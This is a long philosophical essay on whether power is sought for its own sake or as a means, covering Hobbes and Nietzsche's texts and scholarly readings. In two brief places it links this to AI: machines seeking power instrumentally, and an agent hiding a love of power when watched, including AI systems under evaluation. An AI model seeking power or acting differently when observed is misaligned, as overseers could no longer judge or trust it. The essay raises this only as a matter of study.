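# The will to power: power as a basic drive and power as a means

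## Power as an end, as a means and as a way of acting

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) used the term "will to power" for a striving for power that he found in all living things. He thought survival and pleasure were by-products of it. An older and more common view is that power is a tool. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people try to master one another mainly because their safety depends on it. Most later theorists have also explained the pursuit of power by what it helps people get, and some writers on artificial intelligence now expect machines with very different goals to seek power for the same reason.

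The two views disagree about whether an agent (anything that acts in pursuit of goals), such as a politician or a baboon fighting for rank, wants power for its own sake or uses it to get something else. This is hard to settle because both kinds of agent will do many of the same things. A third possibility is that power is a feature of how an agent pursues its goals, whatever they are.

### Ends, means and drives

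A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it helps bring about something else. One thing can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. People may want power in both ways at once, so it is often more useful to ask how much they would still want it if it stopped being useful than to ask whether it is an end or a means.

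The same entry distinguishes means from instances. If someone refrains from yelling at a drunken reveller because they want to be civil, their restraint is an instance of civility, not a means of obtaining it later. Similarly, a person who wanted power for itself might want a particular office as an instance of power. An observer could easily mistake this for ordinary ambition that serves some further goal.

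Whether power is good is a separate question from whether an agent wants it for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the usual definition: something has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake. An agent can want something for its own sake even if it has no intrinsic value.

Nietzsche's psychology also uses the notion of a drive (*Trieb*), a lasting disposition towards a kind of activity that also shapes what a person notices, feels and values. Paul Katsafanas (2013), in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, defends this definition against two simpler ones. Some commentators treat drives as mere tendencies, but Nietzsche credits drives with a view of the world, and it makes no sense to credit a tendency such as forgetting one's keys every morning with one. Others treat drives as little agents inside the person, which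 leaves agency as puzzling as before because it explains one agent by positing several more. On Katsafanas's account, a drive operates through the person's own perceptions and feelings. It also leads the person to look for occasions to act, without waiting for a stimulus, sometimes by distorting how the surroundings appear.

A drive's aim also differs from its object, which Katsafanas lists among the main features of drives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, the aim of the eating drive is eating, and its object may be a particular ice cream. Finishing the ice cream uses up the object, but the drive remains. If there is a drive towards power, winning an election is only one occasion for it, and the winner will soon look for another. The winner may also be unaware of this, since Nietzsche thought people were largely ignorant of their own drives.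 So a sincere claim to want office only to do good would not settle much about whether the drive is at work.

### Three senses of power

So far the word "power" has gone undefined, and writers on Nietzsche use it for at least three things. Andrew Huddleston, in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, separates them:

- *Power as capacity* consists in the features of an agent that enable it to bring about its goals. To strive for power in this sense is to develop or keep up such features.
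- *Power as dominance* consists in having succeeded in bringing about one's goals and in feeling, correctly, that one has. Despite its name it need not involve control over anyone else.
- *Power as overcoming* consists in meeting obstacles and resistance and defeating them.

Capacity, the overcoming of resistance and the justified feeling of success usually occur together. A strong climber has the capacity to reach the summit, overcomes the rock face on the way up, and justifiably feels successful at the top. Huddleston takes an extreme case from the philosopher Ken Gemes, in which a being can bring about anything by wishing for it. Nothing could be more powerful in the sense of capacity, but the being never meets resistance, so it has no power if power is just the overcoming of resistance. Huddleston concludes that overcoming cannot be all there is to power, and the case does seem to show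 at least that.

An agent that wants capacity would be glad to see every obstacle vanish, while an agent that wants to overcome obstacles needs a supply of them, which growing capacity tends to use up. "Wanting power" can therefore refer to two desires that call for opposite actions. Here, "power" without a qualifier means capacity, the ability to bring about whatever one wants. Control over other people is one form of it.

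### Hobbes and the instrumental view

Hobbes also has capacity in mind. In the tenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he defines a man's power as his "present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". He counts strength, prudence and eloquence among these means. Riches also count if their owner is generous, because generosity wins friends and servants, while a miser's riches only attract envy and make him a target. A reputation for power is itself power, since people in need of protection gather around whoever has it. The sciences count for little, because hardly anyone can recognise them in another person. Several of these powers help their owner acquire more of the same, so Hobbes compares power to a heavy body in motion, which gathers speed as it goes.

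Having explained how power can grow, Hobbes turns in the next chapter, *Of the Difference of Manners*, to why people want it to keep growing. He argues that happiness is a continual progress of desire from one object to the next, with no final goal, and that a person whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. People therefore want to make sure they can get whatever they will desire later, as well as enjoy a good thing once. This gives rise to the "perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death" that Hobbes attributes to all mankind.

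Hobbes argues that people seek more power because they cannot otherwise hold on to the means of living well that they already have. They need not be greedy for some greater delight, and they might well be content with moderate power if they could rely on keeping it. Even kings work to secure what they have, through laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done so, some come to want fame from new conquest, while others want ease and pleasure, or admiration for their skill in some art.

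A life spent accumulating power is thus poor evidence for either view. Hobbes explains it by insecurity, but a drive that no particular success can exhaust would also produce it. The two explanations differ over what happens when the insecurity ends. If power was only ever a means to safety and comfort, the person should then accumulate it more slowly or stop.

### Power as a manner of pursuit

The third possibility is that power is a way of acting. The philosopher John Richardson proposed this as an interpretation of Nietzsche in 1996, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a related idea to Bernard Reginster. On this view, each drive has its own first-order aim, such as eating or knowing, and counts as will to power because it tends to overcome resistance (Reginster) or extend its control (Richardson) while pursuing that aim. An agent with such drives could want many different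 things, none of them power, and still pursue them all in this way.

The proposal is attractive because it gives power a role throughout a psychology without claiming, implausibly, that people never aim at anything else. But nearly everything worth doing involves some resistance, so an observer can see resistance being overcome in almost any successful action and mistakenly conclude that the agent was seeking it. Huddleston compares this to assuming that a pilot who has to fly through clouds to get from one city to another is aiming at the clouds. To learn whether a pilot likes clouds, one would have to offer a clear route and see whether the pilot turned it down.

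### Three routes to one goal

To apply this idea to power, suppose an agent has a goal worth 10 to it and three ways of pursuing it. Route A is certain to reach the goal but leaves the agent with no power. Route B has a 90% chance of reaching the goal and leaves the agent powerful whether or not it succeeds. Route C meets opposition, has an 80% chance of reaching the goal, and leaves the agent with no power. The value of a route is the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its chance, added up over all the outcomes.

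An agent that cares only about the goal scores routes A, B and C at 10, 9 and 8, and takes A. If the agent also values holding power in itself at 2, route B rises to 9 + 2 = 11 and wins. If the agent instead places no value on holding power but adds 3 for overcoming opposition when it succeeds, success by route C is worth 13, so the route scores 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 and wins. The last column of the table adds an agent that wants dominance in Huddleston's sense and values the justified feeling of success at an extra 2.

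| Route | Goal only | Power worth 2 | Overcoming worth 3 | Success worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: certain, no power | **10** | 10 | 10 | **12** |
| B: 90%, power | 9 | **11** | 9 | 10.8 |
| C: 80%, opposition | 8 | 8 | **10.4** | 9.6 |

The agent in the last column makes the same choices as the agent in the first. It gets its bonus whenever it reaches the goal, so the safest route to the goal is also the safest route to the bonus. Telling the two agents apart would require a different choice, such as whether to reach the goal themselves or have someone else bring it about.

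Choosing route B seems a clear sign of wanting power for itself only because the example ends after one goal. If the first agent, which cares only about goals, has a second goal tomorrow, also worth 10, power raises its chance of reaching that goal from 50% to 70%. The combined values for today and tomorrow are then 15 for A, 16 for B and 13 for C. Each total is 5 more than the power-loving agent's score for the same route, so the two agents will agree on every choice among these routes, including gambles. Hobbes's restless people are in this position nearly all the time, because they always have later goals to pursue.

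A change in circumstances separates the two agents. If both learn that there will be no second goal, or that power will not help with it, the first goes back to A and the second stays with B. An agent might choose route C and take on an opponent to gain practice or to frighten off later opponents, which are both ordinary instrumental reasons. To rule these out, a test needs opposition that teaches the agent nothing and that nobody else will hear about. A further test is to offer an obstacle with no goal behind it. An agent that values overcoming as a final end has a reason to take it on, while one that values overcoming only as a way of pursuing other things should have no interest in it.

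Conduct therefore separates the motives only when the option that brings power is not the one that best serves the goal. If an agent takes B knowing that power has no further use, that is some evidence that it values power as an end. Taking A is much weaker evidence that it does not, because B's 10-point lower chance of success would lower the expected value of the goal by 1, and the agent may value power at less than that. Repeating the choice with different odds would narrow the estimate. The agent that values power at 2 should become indifferent between A and B when B's chance of success falls to 80%, since 8 + 2 = 10. Decision theorists infer the strength of preferences from choices in a similar way, though the results will vary with living agents: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mood and sleepiness can change how strongly a desire moves someone without changing how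 much they want its object.

Hobbes treats power as a means to security, but in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he mentions people who take pleasure in contemplating their own power in acts of conquest, "which they pursue farther than their security requires". Others who would gladly live within modest bounds must then expand too, because they cannot survive long by defence alone. An observer therefore could not tell from conquest alone who enjoyed power for its own sake and who sought only security.

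A strong state changes that, because it provides the security by other means. Hobbes thought most people would then accept peace as long as others did. *War by Other Means* (2018), a study of the power seeker in Hobbes's political philosophy, discusses those who would not, whose passions he considered too stubborn for education to correct. It interprets Hobbes as accommodating them too, by giving them reasons to feign civility in public, which would let them keep exploiting their fellow citizens. If that is right, his purely instrumental account covers most people but not all. Such cases also expose a weakness in judging motives by conduct, since an agent that loves power and expects to suffer for showing it has a good instrumental reason to take route A whenever someone is watching.

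The same test applies to all the evidence, whether it comes from animals fighting over rank, people in laboratory games or AI systems under evaluation. Seeking power is evidence that an agent wants it for its own sake only to the extent that the agent had nothing else to gain and knew it. If the agent holds back, that is evidence against such a desire only if it had no reason to hide one.

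## What Nietzsche wrote about the will to power

Nietzsche never set out the will to power systematically. He wrote about it in short passages across several books between 1882 and 1888, on subjects ranging from why people do each other favours to the inner nature of the physical world. The doctrine seems much broader in some passages than in others, so their dates and wording matter.

### The published passages

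Nietzsche's idea of the will to power began as a remark about the feeling of power. In section 13 of *The Gay Science* (1882), he argued that people exercise power over others both by helping and by hurting them. Hurting suits people who have not yet made their power felt, because someone in pain looks for the cause, while someone enjoying himself rarely does. People are kind mostly to those who already depend on them. Nietzsche thought kindness was usually more pleasant, because a wish to do harm shows a lack of power, and acting on it risks revenge and failure. Only people unusually greedy for the feeling of power would rather subdue someone who resists. He thought the desire for this feeling explained even martyrs, who give up their lives to keep their sense of being above everyone who lacks the truth.

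In this early version, which concerns only human beings, people want to feel powerful. A martyr whose beliefs are false can feel as powerful as one whose beliefs are true. If only the feeling mattered, power would be a means to a pleasant experience, and a convincing illusion of power would work just as well.

Nietzsche first used the phrase "will to power" in print in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–5), a philosophical story about a wandering teacher. He developed it most fully in a chapter of the second part, "On Self-Overcoming", where Zarathustra reports what he learned by watching living things. He says that all living things obey something, and that those that cannot obey themselves take orders from others. He finds commanding harder than obeying, because a commander carries the burden of those who obey and puts himself at risk. Zarathustra concludes that there is a will to power wherever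 there is life, even in servants, who submit to someone stronger so that they can be masters of someone weaker. He adds that the greatest living things risk their lives for power.

In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, Nietzsche extends the will to power to all life, though he gives the claim to a fictional character and offers little evidence for it. Zarathustra says that even the servant wants to be a master, but Hobbes could explain the servant just as well, as someone seeking protection.

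The phrase "will to power" appears in eleven sections of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), more than in any other book Nietzsche published. In section 23 he complains that moral prejudice has kept psychologists from examining the mind deeply, and he proposes to treat psychology as the study of the forms that the will to power takes and how they develop. He asks readers to consider that hatred, envy and the lust to rule may be among the conditions of life, and that good impulses may derive from bad ones. The Stoics wanted to live according to nature, but Nietzsche argues in section 9 that they really wanted nature to conform to Stoicism, and he calls philosophy the most spiritual form of the will to power. The Stoic in this example exercises power by interpreting the world to fit his morality, and he need not control anybody else.

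In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, power plainly includes power over others. Nietzsche allows that people of similar strength within one group can refrain from injuring and exploiting each other. But he thinks that making this restraint the principle of a whole society would deny life, because living things by nature appropriate and overpower what is weaker. He adds that a group of equals, if it is alive, must do to other groups what its members refrain from doing to one another. He compares hopes for a society without exploitation to a promise to invent a form of life with no organic functions. The comparison is weak because the fact that animals have to take in food does not show that a society has to live off other people. Nietzsche offers little support for that step beyond calling exploitation the fundamental fact of all history.

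Nietzsche returned to the subject twice in 1887. In section 349 of *The Gay Science*, part of a fifth book he added that year, he writes that the fundamental instinct of life aims at the expansion of power and often risks or sacrifices self-preservation for it. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (second essay, section 12), he warns historians of punishment against inferring why a thing arose from what it is now good for. He argues that customs and organs acquire new purposes when something stronger takes them over, and he describes everything that happens in the organic world as an overpowering of this kind. He also objects to the English philosopher Herbert Spencer's definition of life as an adjustment of inner conditions to outer ones. He says adaptation is a secondary reaction, which follows after spontaneous forces have expanded and imposed new forms.

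In section 7 of the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality*, Nietzsche claims that every animal seeks the conditions in which it can use all its strength and feel most powerful, and avoids whatever gets in the way. He uses this to explain why so many great philosophers, including Descartes, Spinoza and Kant, never married. He adds that this path to power leads in most cases to unhappiness.

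The last of the main passages is section 2 of *The Antichrist*, which Nietzsche wrote in 1888 and which was published only after his mental collapse. It consists mostly of definitions. Good is whatever heightens the feeling of power, the will to power and power itself in human beings; bad is whatever comes from weakness; and happiness is the feeling that one's power is growing and overcoming a resistance. These definitions mostly concern what is worth having, so someone could accept them and still believe that most people want only comfort.

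The passages differ in scope and in how firmly Nietzsche commits himself:

- *Human psychology.* He writes about human motives in section 13 of *The Gay Science* and section 23 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, and about human good in *The Antichrist*.
- *All life.* This is the subject of "On Self-Overcoming", of sections 13 and 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, of section 349 of *The Gay Science* and of both passages in the *Genealogy*. Apart from Zarathustra's speech, he asserts the claim in his own voice.
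- *The whole world.* He extends the idea to inanimate nature in section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, as a hypothesis, and in section 22, as one possible interpretation. In the *Genealogy* he also refers in passing to a will to power at work in all events.

So the claim he made most often and with the fewest reservations is the one about living things.

### Survival as a by-product

Nietzsche usually introduced the will to power in opposition to some other basic drive, most often self-preservation. His shortest argument against self-preservation is in section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where he warns physiologists not to treat it as the cardinal drive of an organism. (Helen Zimmern's old English translation has "psychologists", which makes the remark look narrower than it is.) He writes that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, and that self-preservation is "only one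 of the indirect and most frequent results".

Nietzsche reverses Hobbes's order of explanation by starting from the exercise of strength and treating safety as its usual result. A young tree that grows towards the light as fast as it can tends to outlive its neighbours, but on his view it does not grow in order to outlive them. Observers mistake survival for the aim because it is a "frequent" result. Some English quotations have "infrequent", which removes this explanation.

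Nietzsche's only argument in this section is that good method uses as few principles as possible, and that an instinct of self-preservation is superfluous if the will to power already explains the behaviour. But a defender of self-preservation can use the same reasoning to call the will to power superfluous, since creatures that try to survive will often gather strength, so this reasoning doesn't show which principle to drop. Cases in which a creature gives up its safety for power could help, and Nietzsche points to some, including the martyrs and Zarathustra's greatest beings. These cases are the right kind of evidence against the view that survival is the basic aim, but they are weaker evidence for his own view, because a creature may risk its life for its young, or a martyr for a belief, without seeking power.

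#### Spinoza

In the same section, Nietzsche blames the idea of an instinct of self-preservation on an inconsistency in the philosopher Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677). Spinoza had argued in his *Ethics* that nothing can be destroyed except by an external cause, and that each thing therefore strives to persist in its being as far as it can. He also denied that nature acts for the sake of ends. Nietzsche seems to have thought that the striving to persist brought a purpose back into nature, despite this denial. He admired the denial itself. In a message of 1881 that Wiesmann (2013) quotes, he was delighted to have found a precursor in Spinoza and said that they agreed on five main points.

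The charge could easily apply to Nietzsche's own view, because a will that aims at power has a purpose too. His talk of discharging strength may be an attempt to avoid this objection, since a drawn bow releases its force without having a goal. But a bow has less force after it shoots, so it is not obvious why a creature that mainly wants to discharge its strength would accumulate power.

Nietzsche overstates his contrast with Spinoza. Wiesmann explains that Nietzsche opposes a principle of increase to Spinoza's principle of preservation, but doubts that this was as original as Nietzsche claimed. Spinoza held that the mind strives to imagine whatever increases the body's power of acting, and he defined joy as a passage to greater perfection. His striving to persist therefore already includes a striving to become more capable, which is fairly close to what Nietzsche proposed instead.

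#### Schopenhauer

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860), the philosopher who most influenced the young Nietzsche, taught that the inner nature of everything is a blind will, which appears in living creatures as a will to life. Zarathustra replies that there is no will to existence, because what does not exist cannot want anything and what already exists cannot still want existence. This argument fails as it stands, since a creature that exists can want to go on existing. Zarathustra makes a better point when he says that living things value many things more than life itself, as they show by risking their lives.

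In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche calls the will to power simply the will to life, and in section 349 of *The Gay Science* he calls it the will of life. He seems to be correcting Schopenhauer's account of what living things strive for while keeping the idea that they all strive for one thing.

#### Darwinism

In section 349, Nietzsche also attacks the Darwinian "struggle for existence". He thinks that wanting only to preserve oneself is a symptom of distress. He argues that Spinoza was bound to find self-preservation decisive because he had consumption, and that English Darwinists were influenced by their overcrowded country and by ancestors who had known hardship. He says that abundance and waste are the rule in nature and distress is the exception, and that most struggles, large and small, are about growth and superiority.

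Nietzsche's remarks about illness and ancestry might explain why someone holds a belief, but they are not evidence against it. His claim about abundance is factual and could be wrong. He also treats the struggle for existence as a theory of what organisms want. Darwin used the phrase broadly and metaphorically, to include leaving offspring, and natural selection can favour creatures that survive even if none of them wants to. Nietzsche's objection is therefore stronger against the idea of a drive to survive than against Darwin's theory.

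In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche treats self-preservation as a result of how living things act. A year later, in section 349 of *The Gay Science*, he concedes that a creature in distress does wish to preserve itself, because its circumstances have restricted its deeper instinct. This makes his view more plausible but harder to test, since he can now attribute any creature's caution to distress.

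#### Pleasure

Nietzsche has two replies to hedonism, the theory that creatures ultimately seek pleasure and avoid pain. In the *Genealogy*, he remarks that the path to power usually leads to unhappiness. If animals take it anyway, happiness cannot be their goal. In *The Antichrist*, he defines happiness as the feeling of growing power, which makes pleasure a sign that a creature is getting what it wants. He had already observed in section 19 of *Beyond Good and Evil* that people who will something and succeed enjoy an increased sensation of power.

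A hedonist could accept all of that and still say that people seek power for the way it feels. Nietzsche makes this objection easier to raise because he often writes about the *feeling* of power, both in 1882 and in the *Genealogy*. To answer it, he would have to say that creatures prefer real power to a pleasant illusion of it. Most of the passages he published after 1882 suggest that he believed this, since he applies the will to power to organisms that could hardly have a flattering view of themselves, but he never argues for it directly.

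### The argument of section 36

Nietzsche's one extended argument that the whole world is will to power is in section 36 of *Beyond Good and Evil*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing is "given" to us as real except our desires and passions, and thinking is only a relation among our drives.
2. Good method requires us to try to manage with one kind of causality before we assume several, and to push the attempt as far as it will go.
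3. We believe that the will is a cause. Our belief in causality in general is at bottom this belief.
4. Will can act only on will, and cannot act on matter such as nerves.
5. We must therefore try out the hypothesis that wherever there are effects, will is acting on will, even in mechanical events.
6. Suppose we could also explain all our drives as developments of one basic form of will, the will to power, and trace every organic function back to it, including nutrition and reproduction.
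7. We would then have earned the right to call all active force will to power.

Nietzsche made the same demand for economy in section 13, and he says he is willing to follow it "all the way to nonsense". But he could not reach his conclusion from economy alone, because a materialist could also accept only one kind of causality, by taking physical causality as basic and explaining the will in terms of it. Only the first premise, that our inner life is the one thing we know directly, rules this out. That premise is open to doubt, and even if it is true, matter might be quite unlike the part of the world we know from inside.

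Nietzsche commits himself to little of this. He starts from an assumption, calls the causality of the will a hypothesis, and makes his conclusion depend on the success of two large explanatory projects. He presents only one part as his own proposition, that all our drives develop from the will to power.

Maudemarie Clark, who reads the will to power as an expression of Nietzsche's values, raised a more damaging objection in *Nietzsche on Truth and Philosophy* (1990). She argued that Nietzsche rejects the third premise elsewhere, so he can hardly have accepted the argument. In section 127 of *The Gay Science*, he treats the belief that the will is a cause as a relic of belief in magic, and he limits will to intellectual beings, which would exclude most organisms. In section 19 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, a few pages before the argument, he describes willing as a bundle of sensations, thoughts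 and an emotion of command, united only by their name. He adds that people usually will something only when they can expect their bodies to obey, and then credit the will with the result. In *Twilight of the Idols*, written in 1888, he says that the will moves nothing and merely accompanies events.

One possible reply is that Nietzsche is criticizing the conscious act of will in these passages. In section 19 he says that "underwills", the subordinate parts of a person, carry out commands. If "will" in section 36 means drives of that sort, the third premise may withstand the objection. Section 21 is harder to answer, because there he calls cause and effect conventional fictions and denies any causal connection in things as they are in themselves. Yet in section 36 he relies on causality to reach a conclusion about the world's "intelligible character", Kant's term for what something is in itself.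 Clark's objection seems strong enough to rule out using section 36 as a proof. It does not show that Nietzsche disbelieved the conclusion, since he may have liked the hypothesis while knowing that the case for it was incomplete.

Section 22 suggests that Nietzsche saw his claim that the whole world is will to power as an unusual kind of hypothesis. He imagines an interpreter who looks at the same nature as the physicists but finds a ruthless enforcement of claims to power where they find obedience to laws. The interpreter agrees with them that events take a "necessary" and "calculable" course. Nietzsche replies "so much the better" to the objection that this too is only interpretation. If the two accounts predict the same events, no observation can favour one over the other, so evidence about behaviour cannot test the claim about the whole world. Such evidence can test his claims about people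 and other living things, because they imply that creatures will sometimes give up safety or comfort for power.

### The notebooks

Many readers know a bolder version of the doctrine from *The Will to Power*, a book that others compiled from Nietzsche's notebooks. After he collapsed in January 1889, his sister, Elisabeth Förster-Nietzsche, took control of his papers. She and his friend Heinrich Köselitz, also known as Peter Gast, led the compiling. The first edition, of 1901, had 483 sections, and the 1906 edition, which became the familiar one, had 1,067. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the editing had little basis in Nietzsche's surviving plans and suffered from Elisabeth's anti-Semitism, which had greatly distressed him.

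Nietzsche himself planned a work called *The Will to Power*. He began sketching plans for it in 1885 and announced it near the end of the *Genealogy*. At the end of August 1888 he replaced these plans with one for a "revaluation of all values", and he used some of the drafts in *Twilight of the Idols* and *The Antichrist*. The preface to the first English translation of *The Will to Power* still described it as his intended masterpiece, but acknowledged that its editors had started with little more than a vast collection of notes and rough drafts.

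In the 1960s two Italian scholars, Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari, prepared a complete critical edition from the manuscripts, with the notes in order of date, so readers could see each note alongside what Nietzsche wrote around the same time. Montinari showed that the compilers of *The Will to Power* had cut up some notes and joined others without saying so. The notes are genuine, but the two editors discredited the idea that the notes formed a finished work.

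Several well-known claims rest mainly on these notes. One is that the world is will to power and nothing besides, which Nietzsche stated outright in 1885. A year later he published nearly the same words at the end of section 36, but only as the conclusion of a series of suppositions. He may have become more cautious, or he may have thought a hypothesis would persuade more readers. In another note, he sketched a physics in which every body strives to master all of space and meets other bodies doing the same. The notes also contain his most explicit statement that living things seek out resistance, and so need displeasure as well as pleasure. The published books offer some support for that idea. In them he writes that proud people despise easy prey, and he includes overcoming a resistance in his definition of happiness.

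Scholars disagree about how far to trust Nietzsche's notebooks. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought they were the key to understanding his philosophy. In *Nietzsche*, an overview of the philosopher's work, Huddleston lists John Richardson and Bernard Reginster among those who use the notebooks extensively and Clark among those who tend to avoid them. Huddleston is sceptical of them too, because people write down ideas they are only toying with or intend to refute, and some of the notes summarise or copy out other authors. He also observes that scholars who rely on the notebooks tend to like the ideas in them.

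Some scholars argue that Nietzsche abandoned the project altogether. Their evidence is that in 1888 he asked his landlord to burn some notes that were later included in the compilation. Jing Huang (2019) found that only eleven of its sections came from those notes and that they mention the feeling of power only once, so the request is little evidence about the will to power. It seems reasonable to use the notebooks to clarify what Nietzsche published, and to give less weight to claims found only there.

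### What the texts leave open

Even without the notebooks, there is little doubt that Nietzsche denied that power is only a means to survival or pleasure. He wrote in his own voice that living things give up both for power, and he explained both as by-products of striving for it. He mostly asserted the cases that would support him rather than giving evidence for them, so whether he was right is a separate question.

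Nietzsche is much less clear about what living things want when they want power. He says that they want to discharge their strength (*Beyond Good and Evil*, section 13), to expand their power (*The Gay Science*, section 349), and to grow and gain predominance (*Beyond Good and Evil*, section 259). Proud people in the 1882 edition of *The Gay Science* look for worthy opponents, while the animals in the *Genealogy* avoid every hindrance on their way to power. An animal might avoid distractions and still welcome a challenge, but Nietzsche does not explain how to tell a distraction from a challenge.

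Nietzsche is inconsistent about whether every living thing has a will to power. In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil* he identifies it with life. But in section 6 of *The Antichrist* he writes that there is decline wherever the will to power is lacking, which implies that some living things lack it, or at least have too little of it. If so, it may be a mark of healthy life more than a drive common to all life, and the passages where he calls it universal would have to be read as claiming less than their wording suggests.

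## Rival readings of what the will to power aims at

Suppose a climber wants to reach a summit. She can afford the cable car but climbs the rock face instead, which takes all day and puts her in some danger. Most commentators on Nietzsche could agree that she shows a will to power, but they would disagree about what she is after, because his books leave it unclear whether a creature that strives for power wants to grow, to defeat something or simply to use its strength.

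### Power as the goal of every drive

On the simplest reading, every drive aims at power. A climber climbs because it makes her stronger or raises her standing among other climbers, and she would take the cable car if that brought her more power, for example if a rich patron was waiting at the top. Nietzsche sometimes writes as if he believed this. In section 6 of *Beyond Good and Evil* he says that every drive wants to be master of the others, and in section 36 he proposes that they all develop from the will to power.

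But he seldom explains people's behaviour in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a psychology with one underlying drive fits badly with the variety of his explanations. Stern (2015), in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives*, lists what Nietzsche calls drives, including anger, hope, pity, stubbornness, tenderness, thievery, obedience, doubt, and a drive towards gentle sunlight and little talking. If these were all disguises of one drive, as a defender of the simple reading could claim, then Nietzsche would have named only a disguise when he traced an action to tenderness, and it would be odd for him to distinguish the disguises so carefully.

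A second difficulty is that if power is the ability to get what one wants, a creature that wanted only power would have no use for it and could not tell which abilities to acquire. Maudemarie Clark avoids this problem in *Nietzsche on Truth and Philosophy* by treating the will to power, so far as it belongs to psychology, as one human desire among others, the desire to be effective in getting whatever else one wants. On this view, the climber may simply have more of this desire than the people in the cable car.

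Belliotti (2017), in *Nietzsche's Will to Power*, also rejects the simple reading. He blames it for the common misunderstandings that the will to power is merely an impulse to accumulate power and that it is merely an impulse to oppress people.

### A drive's aim and its object

Other readings start by distinguishing a drive's aim, which is a kind of activity, from its object, which is only the occasion for that activity. Katsafanas, who takes the distinction from Sigmund Freud, gives the example of an aggressive man whom nobody has provoked. He takes a cashier's distraction as a snub, or another driver's lane change as an attack, because his drive needs something to act on.

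If the climber has a drive to climb, the drive's aim is climbing and its present object is this mountain. The cable car would take her to the top without any climbing, which explains why she refuses it without reference to power. She may like climbing as another person likes lying in the sun, and someone who likes climbing in this way might well prefer easy rock.

The distinction therefore shows how someone can want an activity for its own sake, but a reading of the will to power must also explain why the activity should be difficult or should expand. Katsafanas thinks this follows from the nature of drives, and has built a theory of action on the connection. The drive towards sunlight and little talking is an awkward case for him, since a person can indulge it for years without meeting much opposition.

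### Reginster: overcoming resistance

Bernard Reginster proposed in *The Affirmation of Life* (2006) that power is the activity of overcoming resistance. His main evidence is a note of 1887–8 in which Nietzsche attacks the view that creatures pursue only pleasure. *Nietzsche's Account of Human Excellence* (Krch, 2014) reconstructs the argument. Nietzsche claims that all growth and movement involve striving against something that resists. Reginster thinks Nietzsche also accepted Schopenhauer's view that to suffer is to have an obstacle between one's will and its goal, so every action contains some displeasure. Yet creatures keep looking for such struggles. Nietzsche says that the trees in a jungle fight each other for power, not happiness. Reginster infers that power must be success in the struggle itself.

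Resistance exists only relative to some desire. A rock face, for example, is an obstacle only to someone who wants to get up it. Someone with a will to power must therefore want other things besides overcoming resistance, or she would never meet any. She must also want something to obstruct those other desires for a while, because if she could satisfy them at once she would have nothing to overcome. Each success also ends the activity she wanted. A climber who reaches the summit has to find another mountain, probably a harder one, since the kind of climbing she has mastered now offers her little resistance.

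Reginster's reading gives Nietzsche an answer to Schopenhauer, who thought life was bad partly because no satisfaction lasts. Someone who wants to overcome resistance has no reason to complain about that, since a lasting satisfaction would leave her with nothing to overcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts in the reading's favour that it makes clear whom Nietzsche was arguing against and why.

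While the cable car is running, though, the rock is not an obstacle to reaching the summit. It is only an obstacle to getting there by climbing, so the desire it frustrates cannot be the plain wish to be at the top. The climber must have adopted a more demanding goal, much as golfers want to get the ball into the hole with a club rather than carry it there. On Reginster's reading, the climber's will to power would have led her to adopt her goal. The will to power then depends on other desires but also influences which ones a person has.

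#### Objections and replies

Krch accepts Reginster's conclusion but thinks the note gives it little support. The ancient hedonist Epicurus had already observed that people accept pain for the sake of greater pleasure later. And even if every action involves overcoming an obstacle, the agent may care only about the goal beyond it. Reginster's reply to this second point is that Nietzsche contrasts power with happiness in the note, and Schopenhauer had defined happiness as the satisfaction of desire, so power cannot be the state of having got what one wanted. Krch answers that on Schopenhauer's definition, satisfying any desire for power, including a desire to overcome resistance, would also be happiness. He adds that in other notes from the same period, Nietzsche describes pleasure as something that accompanies success, which is not Schopenhauer's view.

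Krch seems right that the note cannot settle the matter. This seriously weakens Reginster's reading, because he draws almost all his evidence on this point from the notebooks, and critics who avoid them, as Clark tends to, have little reason to accept it. Krch himself relies on the published books, especially the claim in section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil* that living things seek to discharge their strength. He takes discharging strength to be the same as overcoming resistance, which is doubtful, since a person shouting in an empty field can discharge a good deal of strength without overcoming any resistance.

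Ivan Soll made a simpler objection, which Krch also discusses. "Power" ordinarily means a capacity. A weightlifter is strong even when asleep, so it would be strange for Nietzsche to use the word for an activity. Krch replies that Nietzsche's view of the self gave him a philosophical reason for the strange usage. Krch calls this view Heraclitean, after the Greek philosopher of constant change. A passage in the *Genealogy* (first essay, section 13) supports this reply. Nietzsche denies there that a doer exists behind the deed and says that strength cannot help expressing itself as strength, which would mean that power exists only when it is used.

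This shows how Nietzsche could have meant an activity, but not that he always did. When he writes about the expansion of power, he seems to be thinking of something a creature can keep and add to.

Miyasaki (2013), in *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology*, argues that Reginster treats two desires as one. If the climber wants to have overcome the rock, she wants its resistance only as a means and has no reason to look for more. If she wants the activity of overcoming to continue, she must want the resistance to last, which conflicts with wanting to defeat it.

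Reginster explicitly rejects the first option, denying that the will to power aims at the state in which resistance is over. The second seems less damaging than Miyasaki thinks. Someone who enjoys crosswords wants an unsolved puzzle and also wants to solve it. These desires don't contradict each other, because she wants a process that has an ending. She will be sorry when it ends, but Reginster's account already implies that she will then want another.

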